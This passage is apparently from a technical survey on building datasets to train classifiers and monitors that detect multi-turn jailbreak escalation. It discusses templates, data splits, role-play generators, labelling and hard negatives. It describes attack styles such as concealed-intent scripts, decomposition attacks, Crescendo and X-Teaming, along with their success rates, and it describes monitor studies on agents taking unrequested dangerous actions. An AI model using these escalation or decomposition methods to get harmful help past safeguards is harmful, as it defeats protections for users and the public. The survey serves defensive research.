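| Llama 3.1 model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 19.8% | 1.2% | 48.3 → 48.3 | 27.8 → 26.0 |
| 70B | 37.9% | 1.3% | 55.1 → 55.1 | 34.9 → 36.8 |
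| 405B | 50.2% | 0.1% | 64.5 → 64.2 | 32.0 → 32.1 |

The abstract gives the reduced rate as below 1%, but this is true only of the largest model. The smallest model's starting figure is also doubtful, because it matches the one the paper reports elsewhere for the older Llama 3 8B.

Still, the reductions are very large, and the most likely explanation is that the models learned to recognise the scripts. No dialogue appears in both the training and the test data, but the training data covers every scenario and every category. A model that learned to refuse at the end of these 40 scripts would do just as well on this test as one that learned to detect hidden intentions.

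When Jiang and colleagues mixed the dialogues with a similar amount of general preference data, the 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful replies 26% of the time. They suggest that the two sources provided conflicting training signals.

The two side-effect tests, MMLU-Pro and AlpacaEval, do not measure whether the trained models still help the people this training is most likely to affect. A parent who has found something worrying in a child's room, or a teacher worried about a student, may describe the situation much as a Red Queen script does. A harm classifier trained on the same dialogues could wrongly flag their conversations, and its builder would need to test it on harmless conversations of this kind to find out.

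### What templates cost and what they offer

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise Red Queen for getting its size from repetition. They argue that many of its conversations have nearly the same form because the dataset reuses 40 templates, and that this limits the range of language. In their comparison of five multi-turn datasets, Red Queen has the lowest diversity score (0.680), while the human-written MHJ scores 0.810. MultiBreak itself, whose dialogues are written by repeatedly retrained models, has the highest score (0.942).

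The list of actions is also repetitive. After removing actions with nearly the same meaning, Song and colleagues counted 656 distinct intents among the 1,400, or 47%. The share was 76% for MHJ and 53% for SafeDialBench, another machine-written set. These counts depend on how similar two intents must be to count as one, and the researchers had an interest in showing that their own benchmark was more varied. But anyone can see the templates' repetition by reading the scripts, so that criticism does not depend on the scores. The comparison leaves out SafeMTData. Its actor-network dialogues are probably more varied than Red Queen's, but nobody has measured both on the same scale.

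Red Queen's repetition is a particular problem for training a classifier because the dataset contains only attacks. The harmless half of the training set must come from elsewhere, perhaps from ordinary chat logs, where none of the scripted sentences occur. The classifier could then separate the two halves perfectly by recognizing a few phrases from each script, without learning to detect harm.

The most obvious advantage of templates is that they need little computation. Forty scripts and 1,400 short phrases produce 56,000 items, and inserting the phrases requires no language model, whereas a closed loop needs several model calls in every turn. Adding 100 actions to Red Queen would produce another 4,000 items with almost no extra computation.

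The builder inserts the action into each dialogue and knows its category, so no judge has to work out what the user wanted. However, these labels describe the request, and some requests are fairly mild. The paper's examples include saying a swear word and judging the German language. Jiang and colleagues found that such actions fit the scenarios badly, and that models often answered with a harmless plan for researching the topic. A builder who labels all 56,000 items as harmful would therefore include a fair number of doubtful cases.

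Templates also let a builder control length. The same occupation and action appear in conversations of three, four and five user turns, so the builder can check whether a classifier's score changes with length. Closed-loop dialogues do not allow this comparison because their length varies with the difficulty of the goal. Jiang and colleagues similarly used their single-turn versions to separate the effect of concealment from that of spreading a request over several turns.

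### Splitting by scenario and action

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold out a random part of the data. Holding out 20% of Red Queen leaves 44,800 items for training and 11,200 for testing. About 1,120 of each scenario's 1,400 items end up in the training data, and each action appears there in about 32 scenarios. Practically every test item therefore combines a script and an action that the classifier has already seen, though not together. A classifier could achieve high recall on such a test purely by memorisation.

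A stricter split keeps both the scripts and the actions apart. Suppose the builder holds out 8 of the 40 scenarios and 280 of the 1,400 actions, a fifth of each:

| | 1,120 training actions | 280 held-out actions |
|---|---|---|
| **32 training scenarios** | 35,840: train | 8,960: drop |
| **8 held-out scenarios** | 8,960: drop | 2,240: test |

The items in the other two cells share either their scenario or their action with the training data, so they cannot go into the test set. Putting them into the training set would reveal the held-out scenarios or actions. The builder therefore has to drop 17,920 items, or 32% of the dataset, and the test set shrinks from 11,200 items to 2,240. Without the single-turn versions, holding out 6 of 30 scenarios and the same 280 actions leaves 26,880 conversations for training and 1,680 for testing, with 13,440 dropped.

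After training, the classifier can score the dropped items in two separate groups, familiar scripts with new actions and new scripts with familiar actions. If it detects nearly all of the first group and far fewer of the second, it has learned the scripts.

Choosing the 8 test scenarios at random could put the three-turn police script in the test set while the four-turn version, which repeats much of its text, stays in training. Holding out two occupations or relationships in all four lengths avoids this overlap and also gives 8 scenarios. The neighbour and relative scripts are nearly identical apart from the word for the other person, so they belong on the same side of the split.

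The builder should also group similar actions and hold out whole groups, aiming for about 20 actions from each of the 14 categories. If two actions mean almost the same thing and the builder holds out one of them at random, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training data.

A test set of 2,240 items also seems more precise than it is, because the items come from only 8 scripts. A classifier that catches everything in seven of them and nothing in the eighth has a recall of 87.5%. Chatbots are similarly uneven. Jiang and colleagues found that a script that worked on a model tended to work in all categories of harm. Repeating the split five times, with two different occupations or relationships and a different fifth of the actions each time, tests every script once and shows how much the result depends on the split.

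Hu and colleagues, whose benchmark includes 802 Red Queen dialogues, guard against overlap by removing any test conversation that matches a training conversation as a whole, in two or more messages at the start or the end, or in the first or last user turn. The check on the last user turn matters most for Red Queen, because in the printed multi-turn scripts that turn is the same for all 1,400 actions, while the first turn contains the action and so varies. This rule would remove every multi-turn dialogue from the test half of a random split.

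The rule separates the scripts but does not separate the actions, and it catches only exact matches. In the three-turn versions, the closing request uses almost the same words whatever the occupation or relationship, and the small changes are enough to avoid an exact match. Holding out whole scenarios does not solve this problem either, because a classifier could still recognise the closing request in scripts it has never seen. Only dialogues from another source would show whether it had learned anything more.

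SafeMTData is easier to split because its dialogues do not form a grid. The builder can hold out 120 of the 600 instructions with all their routes, which gives a test set of about 336 dialogues and in principle discards none. But the same actor, such as a person or book, can serve several goals, so dialogues that share an actor should also stay on the same side of the split.

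## Role-play generators built from personas and scenarios

In Red Queen, a script fixes who the user is and almost every word of the conversation. In role-play generators, the builder supplies only a persona (a short description of the user) and a scenario or goal, and a language model writes the words. Some builders have one model write both sides of the dialogue as a script. Others have one model play the user while a second model answers turn by turn, much as in Crescendo's closed loop. The single-model method is cheaper, but the dialogue's label is already in the model's instructions when it writes the user's first message, so the wording can reveal the label.

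### A script pipeline in four stages

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, used scripts to train monitors, which are language models that flag harmful requests or dangerous actions by an AI system. They generated one dataset about cyber harm and another about chemical harm. Each starts from a written policy, as in Constitutional Classifiers. The cyber policy blocks requests that aim to attack systems, defraud people or harm individuals, and allows educational, defensive and authorised work. The pipeline then has four stages:

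1. **Seeds.** A model trained only to be helpful reads the policy and writes 10 personas of one sentence each and 200 scenarios, 100 to block and 100 to allow. Each persona has to be plausible for both harmful and harmless requests.
2. **Dialogues.** For each combination of persona, scenario and category (block or allow), the model writes 15 dialogues in one output.
3. **Grading.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answers six yes-or-no questions about each dialogue, such as whether it violates the policy and whether the user's intent is legitimate.
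4. **Filtering.** Martin and Roger remove dialogues on the basis of these grades.

The maximum is 10 × 200 × 2 × 15 = 60,000 dialogues. The model produced 53,333, and filtering removed about one in eight, leaving 46,623.

The factor of 2 in this calculation is puzzling. If the model had used the 100 "block" scenarios only for blocked dialogues and the 100 "allow" scenarios only for allowed ones, the maximum would have been 30,000. Either the model wrote 200 scenarios for each category, or it used every scenario in both. For anyone copying the pipeline, it is better to use each scenario in both categories where the scenario permits it, because a classifier can partly tell harmful and harmless dialogues apart by topic if they come from separate lists of scenarios.

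Each dialogue is a single exchange, with one message from the user and one reply, so none of them is an escalation dialogue. A builder could use the same pipeline to generate longer conversations, but Martin and Roger told the model to avoid grey areas, both when it wrote the scenarios and when it wrote the dialogues. These instructions make the labels more reliable, but they would make escalation dialogues harder to generate, because the early turns of such dialogues are grey areas almost by definition.

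The 15 dialogues from one output also share a persona and a scenario, so they are far from independent. As with Red Queen, a builder who wants a meaningful test has to hold out whole scenarios.

### What the monitors learned

Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters as monitors. Each monitor takes a written criterion and a transcript as input and outputs a single token, 1 or 0. Its score is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0.

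On the cyber dialogues themselves, Martin and Roger measured performance with a variant of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. They use this variant for very strong classifiers because ordinary AUROC hardly distinguishes between them. High scores on this data are unsurprising because the instructions excluded difficult cases.

The more interesting test used ControlArena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent carries out a task and sometimes does something dangerous that nobody requested. Training on cyber dialogues alone produced 75% of the improvement that Martin and Roger got by training on other ControlArena transcripts. If direct training had raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92, for example, cyber training would have raised it to 0.89. Adding cyber dialogues to the ControlArena training transcripts also helped, and performance was still improving when the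 dialogues outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1.

The monitors learned to answer with one token, but they also improved at classifying after writing out their reasoning. With written reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.94 after cyber training.

These results give some hope that short, cheap dialogues can help train a classifier for longer conversations, since ControlArena transcripts contain many agent messages and tool calls. But each transcript contains only one user message, so the test involved no escalation by the user. The test also did not involve people trying to obtain harmful help.

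Some of the improvement may also have little to do with harm. Training on film reviews, which Martin and Roger included as an unrelated task, worked surprisingly well on a test of whether a model was secretly solving a second problem. They attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that test.

Two failures suggest that the monitors relied on familiar data more than on the written criterion. In the first, which Martin and Roger call overflowing, a model trained on cyber harm began to flag chemical harm and misinformation even when the prompt asked only about cyber attacks. They call the second sticking. When they showed a trained model the same kind of cyber dialogues but asked whether the user was French, it kept answering yes to the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before training.

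Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures but slightly reduced accuracy. When Martin and Roger instead shuffled 3,000 classification examples into 200,000 instruction examples, the single-token classification answers had little influence on training, because an average instruction example contributed about 4,000 tokens. Training on classification first preserved most of the benefit.

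### A model in the user's role

When the second model in the two-model design is a real chatbot, only the user is simulated. *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024) is an early example that studied requests with no harmful goals. Its personas came from twenty real participants, who stated their age group, gender, race, level of education and whether they were native English speakers. Each participant then used a chatbot, Llama 2 13B, to pursue the same ten goals in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, which produced 200 human dialogues.

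For the simulated versions, Tamoyan and colleagues gave a language model one participant's persona and one goal. The model wrote a message, Llama 2 replied, and the first model then either asked a follow-up question or ended the conversation with an agreed word. Four models played the user in turn, producing 800 simulated dialogues.

Twenty new participants then saw each simulated dialogue next to the human dialogue for the same persona and goal, and tried to pick out the simulated one. They also marked the message that gave it away. If participants couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the wrong one about half the time.

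| Model playing the user | Undetected | Average turns | Average position of the telltale message | Self-replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.0% | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.0% |
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 7.6 | 3.7 | 5.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.5% | 2.6 | 1.7 | 5.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.5% | 7.1 | 2.5 | 69.4% |

Overall, the judges failed to detect 33.75% of the simulated dialogues. Vicuna's dialogues were significantly easier to detect than those of the other three models, but the difference between Mixtral and GPT-4 was not significant. Vicuna often answered its own question instead of waiting for the chatbot, an error listed in the table as a self-reply. GPT-4 rarely did this, but 39% of the time it wrote several alternative messages at once, and the software kept only the first.

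The models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The rates also measure only what the judges noticed when reading, and a classifier trained on thousands of examples could find differences they missed. Later studies have measured many such differences between simulated and human users.

Personas made the simulated language more varied. Tamoyan and colleagues measured the ratio of distinct words to total words in Mixtral's messages. It rose from 0.28 with no personal details to between 0.39 and 0.58 with one, and to 0.61 with all five. But this ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, and a larger vocabulary does not show that the model writes like the person described.

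The personas also covered a narrow group. Every participant had a master's or doctoral degree, and none was over 54. All the simulated users received the same style instructions, such as to stay casual and never say thank you. If a builder used such instructions only for attacks, a classifier could learn to treat polite users as harmless.

Other work applies role-play with several models to harmful conversations. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes *SE-VSim*, which varies the personality of a simulated victim to study who is susceptible to social engineering. The paper's own dataset covers phishing by text message, and its pipeline combines several models with a quality audit. The target in these conversations is a person, so the builder has to simulate both sides.

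### Labels and coherence

A script seems to offer the most control over labels, because the builder can request exactly as many harmful and harmless dialogues as needed. *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) allows a comparison of the two designs. It presents 1,400 professional networking conversations, generated with GPT-4 Turbo, in which one person asks another for sensitive information. A single model wrote 840 of them, and two agents wrote 560. Half of each group were meant to be malicious.

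Three annotators judged each of 400 sampled conversations, and Ai and colleagues compared the majority view with the intended label. They measured agreement with macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each class and averages the two scores, with a maximum of 1. The scripts scored 0.90 and the two-agent conversations 0.94. The samples of 240 and 160 conversations are too small to establish that two agents are better, but the scores give no evidence that scripts follow the intended label more closely.

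From the totals, 120 of the 240 sampled scripts must have been intended as malicious, but the annotators judged 135 to be malicious. Some scripts intended as harmless therefore looked malicious to people. Training a classifier on the intended labels would have taught it to treat those scripts as harmless.

When a simulated user talks to a live chatbot, the simulated user's instructions can supply the intent label, provided it pursues the goal it was given. A judge model still has to label the outcome.

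Scripts have an advantage in coherence, because one model can plan the whole conversation and cannot confuse its role with another model's. Separate models can lose track of the conversation. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, compared simulated counselling with real peer support. The patient's mood never changed between positive, neutral and negative in 43.7% of the two-agent conversations, compared with 0.4% of those that one model wrote in a single pass and 0.8% of the human ones. An attacker model could similarly repeat a request without ever escalating.

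But a smooth progression is not the same as responding to what the other side has written. Gong and colleagues measured responsiveness with conditional mutual information:

I(Xₜ ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ)

Here Xₜ is the counsellor's strategy or emotion, and Yₜ and Yₜ₊₁ are the patient's distress before and after the counsellor's turn. The value is zero if the counsellor's turn adds no information about the patient's next state beyond what the current state provides. The researchers also corrected for the stage of the conversation, because two speakers who both follow a plan can appear to respond to each other.

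The human conversations scored 0.019 bits for the counsellor's emotion. Single-pass conversations by GPT-4o scored 0.001, and 0.002 after the researchers revised the prompt to request more responsive behaviour. The same set of experiments did move the timing of the patients' recovery closer to the human pattern. All eight synthetic datasets, including those generated with separate agents, scored significantly lower than the human data on emotion.

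The parallel with counselling is useful, although counselling is very different from jailbreaking and a language model assigned the emotion labels. A builder can probably instruct a model to escalate slowly, but that alone will not make the simulated user change course in response to a particular reply. A classifier trained on these dialogues may learn the planned escalation schedule and miss people who adapt.

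Some generators deliberately produce user turns that do not respond to earlier ones. *TurnWise* (2026) generates each user turn independently and combines them into a conversation, which avoids drift and the need to simulate a user. The result can provide context for training a chatbot, but its turns cannot refer to one another as they do in an escalation dialogue.

### Realism and cost

The evidence on which design looks more human is contradictory. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) generated four versions of each of 100 job interviews, using each design with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Judge models then compared two versions at a time and chose the one less likely to be machine-written. With Llama 3.3 as both writer and judge, two-agent interviews won 81% of their comparisons and single-prompt scripts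 won 8%. The gap was smaller with GPT-4o in both roles, at 49% to 18%.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, found the opposite in role-played social situations. Human raters judged the scripts more natural, and the separate agents tended to be wordy and repetitive. The two studies used different models and tasks, and De Baer and colleagues describe an instruction to pass for human only in their two-agent design. De Baer and colleagues also used language models as judges, and they cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators only about 66% of the time. The human ratings deserve more weight on whether a dialogue seems natural to people, though Zhou and colleagues collected only 30 for each comparison.

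Dialogue length affects quality in both designs. *DialogueForge* (2025), which combines several ways of generating conversations, reports that quality declines as dialogues get longer. Larger models generally did better, and fine-tuning helped the smaller ones considerably.

The difference in token use is much clearer. The two-agent interviews of De Baer and colleagues used six times as many tokens as the scripts, because the models had to process the conversation again before every turn. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) notes that writing several turns in one model call is efficient, although one turn per call better reflects how people converse.

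Let T be the number of exchanges, u the length of a user message and a the length of a reply, all in tokens. Without counting instructions, the two models together read:

(u + a) · T · (T − 1) + u · T

In *LLM Roleplay*, user messages average about 68 tokens and replies about 286. At those lengths, the models must read 7,420 tokens and write 1,770 to produce a conversation of five exchanges. For ten exchanges, they must read 32,540 and write 3,540. Doubling the length therefore more than quadruples the reading, though systems that store earlier computations can reread text with much less computation.

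Martin and Roger needed 4,000 outputs (10 × 200 × 2) for up to 60,000 single exchanges, while two models conversing with each other would need 600,000 calls to produce 60,000 five-exchange dialogues.

### How a script leaks its label

When one model writes both sides, it can use information that neither speaker should have. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, have to find out whether they have a friend in common. They compared a single model that saw both lists and wrote the conversation with two agents that each saw only their own list.

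Zhou and colleagues recorded where in the conversation the shared friend's name first appeared, on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). The average was 0.13 in the scripts and 0.39 in the two-agent conversations. In the scripts, a character often "guessed" the right name almost immediately.

The same thing happened with endings. In bargaining scenarios, 94% of scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of two-agent conversations. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on scripts, it reached a deal in 93% of its two-agent conversations. The model had learned an artifact of the scripts, and a classifier trained on them could learn it too.

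In an escalation script, the private information is the label. A person's opening message may be equally suitable for a curious student and an attacker. A model that writes the message under the instruction "block" may choose a suspicious topic or include an unnecessary excuse. Under the instruction "allow", it may mention a course or an employer's permission, both of which Martin and Roger's cyber policy lists as signs of a legitimate request. The likelihood ratio measures how much such an opening u₁ reveals:

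LR(u₁) = P(u₁ | attack) / P(u₁ | harmless)

A ratio of 1 means that the opening provides no evidence. If 30% of the scripted attacks but only 10% of the harmless scripts begin with an excuse, an excuse has a ratio of 3, and a classifier will learn to treat it as evidence of an attack. This rule has no value outside the training data if human attackers and ordinary users begin with excuses equally often.

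Readers may not notice such a leak. Ai and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, given at most two examples, scored a macro F1 of only 0.78 when identifying malicious conversations in data it had generated itself. A classifier trained on such data could still pick up the leak.

Using two models solves only part of the problem. The simulated user has no access to future replies or to the outcome of the attack, but its instructions still contain the goal. When Tamoyan and colleagues tried goals with a single question, the simulated user tended to restate that question as its first message. They switched to goals with several parts to get longer conversations. An attacker model might likewise reveal too much of a harmful goal in its first message.

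Zhou and colleagues also tested separate agents that could see each other's private information. In cooperative scenarios, these agents completed their goals about as often as the characters in the scripts did. Using separate agents therefore helps only if the builder also hides each agent's private information from the others.

A builder can prevent the opening from leaking the label by generating it before choosing the label. The model receives a persona and a general topic and writes a first message. The builder then has the model continue that message twice, once as an attack and once as a harmless conversation. Both classes contain the same openings, so every opening has a likelihood ratio of 1. To keep the openings matched, the filter must remove both continuations whenever it rejects one. Real first messages would also work, and *DialogueForge* already starts its ordinary dialogues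 from them.

This method also removes real evidence, since some attackers reveal themselves in their first message. That loss is probably acceptable for a classifier meant to detect escalation, and single-message attacks can supply the missing examples. The later turns are still a problem because the model writes them with the label in its instructions.

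## Labelling the dialogues and adding harmless ones

Every generator starts from a goal or a category, so the easiest way to label a dialogue is to reuse that goal or category. That label describes what the builder requested, which may differ from what the dialogue contains. Builders also disagree about what makes a dialogue harmful, so two classifiers trained on the same text can flag different conversations. The choice of harmless dialogues matters as much as the label, because a classifier learns whatever distinguishes the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

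### What a positive label can mean

In an invented dialogue with five user turns, the user has a harmful goal from the start but asks only general questions in turns 1 and 2. In turn 3, the user asks for something plainly harmful and the assistant refuses. The user rewords the request in turn 4 and gets part of the answer, then gets the rest in turn 5. Turn 5 is the closure turn because the user has now learned enough to carry out the goal.

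A builder could label this dialogue for the user's intent, for a visible attempt, for a harmful reply or for closure. All four labels are positive if the dialogue runs to the end, but they differ if the user gives up earlier:

| Label | Stops after turn 2 | Stops after turn 3 | Stops after turn 4 | Stops after turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Attempt | negative | positive | positive | positive |
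| Harmful reply | negative | negative | positive | positive |
| Closure | negative | negative | negative | positive |

Closure can also happen without any reply that looks harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that achieve it only together. A judge that reads the replies one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

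To withhold a reply before it completes the harm, an operator needs to know the closure turn. But a single turn can be too exact a target in long interactions. For AI agents, which may take dozens of steps, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* marks harm as an interval. In its example, a monitor should get credit for a flag at message 25 or around message 68. A flag at message 1 is far too early, and by message 71 the harm is complete.

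Labels for individual turns still have to be combined into a label for the conversation, and averaging them works badly. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, a dialogue with turns rated 0, 0, 0 and 9 averages 2.25, while a milder one with four turns rated 3 averages 3 and so ranks as worse. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a paper on a layered defence for chatbots, cites an analysis that reached the same conclusion about averaging risk scores. Taking the highest rating ranks these two dialogues correctly, but it cannot detect a decomposition attack in which every turn rates low.

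### Turn labels from human annotators

In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more detailed labels than most builders do. Human annotators labelled 2,177 dialogues turn by turn. The dialogues came from known automated attacks on GPT-4-series models, including the actor-network method. The team used them to train STREAM, a moderator that adds a warning to the user's message when it detects a risk.

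The annotators read the prompts and the replies and decided whether each turn showed an intent to attack. If it did, they assigned it to one or more of 37 categories, each with a severity from 0 (harmless) to 10. The severity ratings let later users choose a different cut-off without annotating the data again.

Kuo and colleagues told the annotators the attacker's goal beforehand. This helps people notice a small step towards the goal, but it biases the labels with hindsight. Suppose 100 attacks and 100,000 real, harmless conversations begin with the same general question. An annotator who knows where the attacks are heading may mark the question as an attack all 100 times. If no harmless dialogue in the training set begins with it, the classifier will learn to flag the question as an attack, and in real traffic it will be wrong 999 out of every 1,000 times it does so. A builder could measure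 this effect by having a second group annotate some of the dialogues without knowing the goal, seeing the turns one at a time.

STREAM reduced the success rate of actor-network attacks on GPT-4.1 from 62% to 14%. For two generators that Kuo and colleagues do not name among their training sources, the rate fell from 88% to 18% with Crescendo but only from 100% to 90% with X-Teaming, another automated attack pipeline. Careful human labels evidently did not make up for the limited range of dialogues.

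Kuo and colleagues also report no false-positive rate on harmless conversations, but there is indirect evidence of false alarms. With STREAM, GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 91.3% to 87.2%. None of the five other moderators lowered it by more than 0.9 points. Kuo and colleagues regard the model's abilities as comparable with and without STREAM, but a moderator that attaches warnings to exam questions might well do the same to ordinary users' messages.

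### The turn that completes the harm

The most precise label in this literature comes from Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads each reply before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it. They define the closure turn as:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

Here xₜ is the conversation through the latest user message and the reply the assistant is about to send, and g is the user's goal. Suff is 1 if xₜ contains enough information for a capable person to carry out g, and 0 otherwise. If Suff is never 1, t* is infinite. The closure turn depends on the replies as well as the requests, so the same user messages might reach closure at turn 3 with one assistant and never with another that gives only general answers.

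To obtain such labels, Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID). They took 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts about chemistry and cybersecurity from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and generated 20 dialogues from each prompt, 16,000 in total. For the harmful prompts, an automated attacker tried several next questions at each point, and a judge model rated the replies. The search ended at the first sufficient reply, so the last turn of each harmful dialogue is its closure turn.

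A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the conversation was sufficient at the marked turn and insufficient one turn earlier. This check is valuable because the judge's printed instructions mention only the goal and a single response, while closure depends on everything the user has learned. Still, the procedure relies on agreement between two language models rather than on experts in chemistry or security.

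Shen and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, in several ways and tested it on dialogues from prompts it had not seen. The first three columns of figures below divide up the harmful dialogues:

| Training method | Blocked at closure | Blocked too early | Missed | Harmless dialogues blocked | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per dialogue | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% | 0.568 |
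| Turn labels, equal weights | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% | 7.0% | 0.361 |
| Turn labels, reweighted | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% | 0.610 |
| TurnGate (reweighted, then reinforcement learning) | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 0.699 |

The overall score combines the share of harmless dialogues that the classifier allows with a timing score for the harmful ones. Blocking at closure earns full credit, blocking early earns partial credit, and a miss earns nothing. For example, blocking at turn 2 when closure comes at turn 4 earns half credit.

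In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, training with turn labels beat training with one label per dialogue only after the researchers gave more weight to the examples where a mistake was more serious. With equal weights, the model trained on turn labels had the lowest overall score of the four, so the figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that turn labels are better across the board. The low score is probably due to imbalance. A harmful dialogue of four turns supplies three examples of "pass" and one of "block", and a harmless dialogue supplies only passes. With equal numbers of such dialogues, only one example in eight is a block, so a model can do well in training by blocking very little.

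Whether an early block is a mistake depends on what the label describes. If it describes the user's intent, blocking a malicious user at turn 2 is correct. Counted this way, the model trained with one label per dialogue stopped 91% of the attacks in time, compared with 82% for TurnGate, but it also blocked more than twice as many harmless dialogues as TurnGate did.

Even with precise labels, the training data still needed to cover many topics. When TurnGate was trained only on chemistry, it missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% when it was trained on cybersecurity. When it was trained only on cybersecurity, its miss rate on chemistry rose from 12% to 41%, and the share of harmless dialogues it blocked rose from under 3% to 26%.

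The definition also makes sufficiency depend on the goal g, which TurnGate never sees. Two users could have identical conversations and receive the same dangerous information, yet only the one who started with a harmful goal would have a closure turn. In MTID, every dialogue that begins from a harmless prompt has t* = ∞ by construction, so even this carefully built dataset takes half of its labels from the generator's goal. One of the printed harmless examples starts from a request to define drug trafficking and ends with a question about weak points in border enforcement. Most people would probably accept it as sociology, but its label comes from the original prompt and not from an assessment of the final reply.

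### How inherited labels go wrong

TrajSafe, the monitor introduced in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, uses the goal as its label openly. Each simulated user receives a goal marked benign or malicious, and the mark stays the same whatever happens in the conversation. TrajSafe has to infer the intent from the dialogue, because only the reward used in training depends on the mark:

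R = ½ · (1 − h) + ½ · s

The first half rewards safe outcomes, using a judge's harmfulness score h between 0 and 1. The second half, s, rewards appropriate intervention. For a benign goal, s is 1 if the monitor never intervenes and at most 0.3 if it does. For a malicious goal, s is 0 if the monitor never intervenes and 1 if it intervenes once or twice, and each further intervention lowers s by 0.3.

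When a malicious user faces an assistant that refuses everything, h is 0, and TrajSafe receives a reward of 0.5 for staying silent and 1 for intervening once. This trains it to react to malicious intent even when the assistant is already refusing. That is reasonable for a monitor that can intervene by asking about the user's purpose, but it would be a strange way to train a classifier of harmful replies.

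The same paper shows how badly a goal label can describe the outcome. The researchers ran 132 malicious scenarios against three assistants without any monitor and used a safety classifier, WildGuard, to identify harmful replies. The last column shows how many dialogues a builder would mislabel by assuming that every malicious goal led to a harmful reply:

| Assistant | Dialogues with a harmful reply | Wrong labels if all 132 count as harmful |
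|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 114 (86%) | 18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56 (42%) | 76 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 (14%) | 113 |

The goals and plans were the same each time, so a labelling rule that is tolerable with a weak target can mislabel most dialogues with a strong one.

The simulated user can also keep a dialogue from reaching its goal. The researchers trained a separate model to play the user because models with safety training may abandon a malicious role or refuse the goal. A builder who skips this step could end up with conversations labelled malicious in which the user asks for nothing harmful. A very small generator might even write the same harmless chat under every label. A builder can easily discover this by reading a few dozen dialogues.

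Keeping only the runs that a judge calls successful removes many of these failures, but the labels then depend on the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge detects 90% of the dialogues that contain a harmful reply and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 86% of the dialogues really contain harm, only about 2% of those the judge flags are wrong. If 14% do, about 41% are wrong:

(0.86 × 0.10) / (0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.10) ≈ 0.41

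The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the number of harmless dialogues it could flag by mistake differs. A judge tested on a poorly defended target can therefore produce bad labels on a well-defended one, and human review is most useful for the few successes the judge reports there.

Splitting a dialogue into several training examples can spread a label further than the builder intended. *TRACE* makes one training example per user turn, containing the dialogue up to and including that turn. If a builder did this and copied an intent label to every example, the harmless question that opens an attack would become a positive example by itself. With closure labels, only the examples that reach the closure turn would be positive.

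The safest practice is to store the goal, the judge's verdict on each reply and any closure turn in separate fields. A builder can then derive whichever label a classifier needs, and correct one field without losing the others.

### Harmless dialogues that resemble attacks

A correct label is of limited use if something simpler predicts it. Suppose every attack in a training set is about chemistry or hacking, and 2% of the ordinary chats in its harmless half are. A classifier that flags those two topics and ignores everything else catches all the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2%. Its AUROC is 0.99:

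0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × ½ = 0.99

The 98% of harmless dialogues that are about other topics score lower than every attack. The remaining 2% tie with the attacks, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUROC is 0.99. If all the harmless dialogues are also about chemistry and hacking, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC falls to 0.5. Only the second test would show that the classifier has learned nothing about harm.

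Length can act as a shortcut in the same way, because most WildChat conversations have a single turn. A builder can filter the chat logs by length, but a classifier can still learn to tell the two halves apart by their sources.

Hard negatives address several of these problems at once. In MTID, the harmless prompts share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, and the same search procedure turns both into dialogues by questioning the assistant until it has a full answer. The harmful and harmless dialogues are therefore similar in topic, questioning style and assistant, which makes them hard for existing tools to tell apart. Even with the full conversation, Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8% of the harmful dialogues, while passing 99.8% of the harmless ones.

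The harmful and harmless dialogues probably still differ in some ways. Questions with a harmless purpose may take fewer turns to answer, and the search abandons paths on which the assistant refuses, which must happen more often with harmful goals. A builder should compare dialogue lengths and the number of refusals in the two halves before training.

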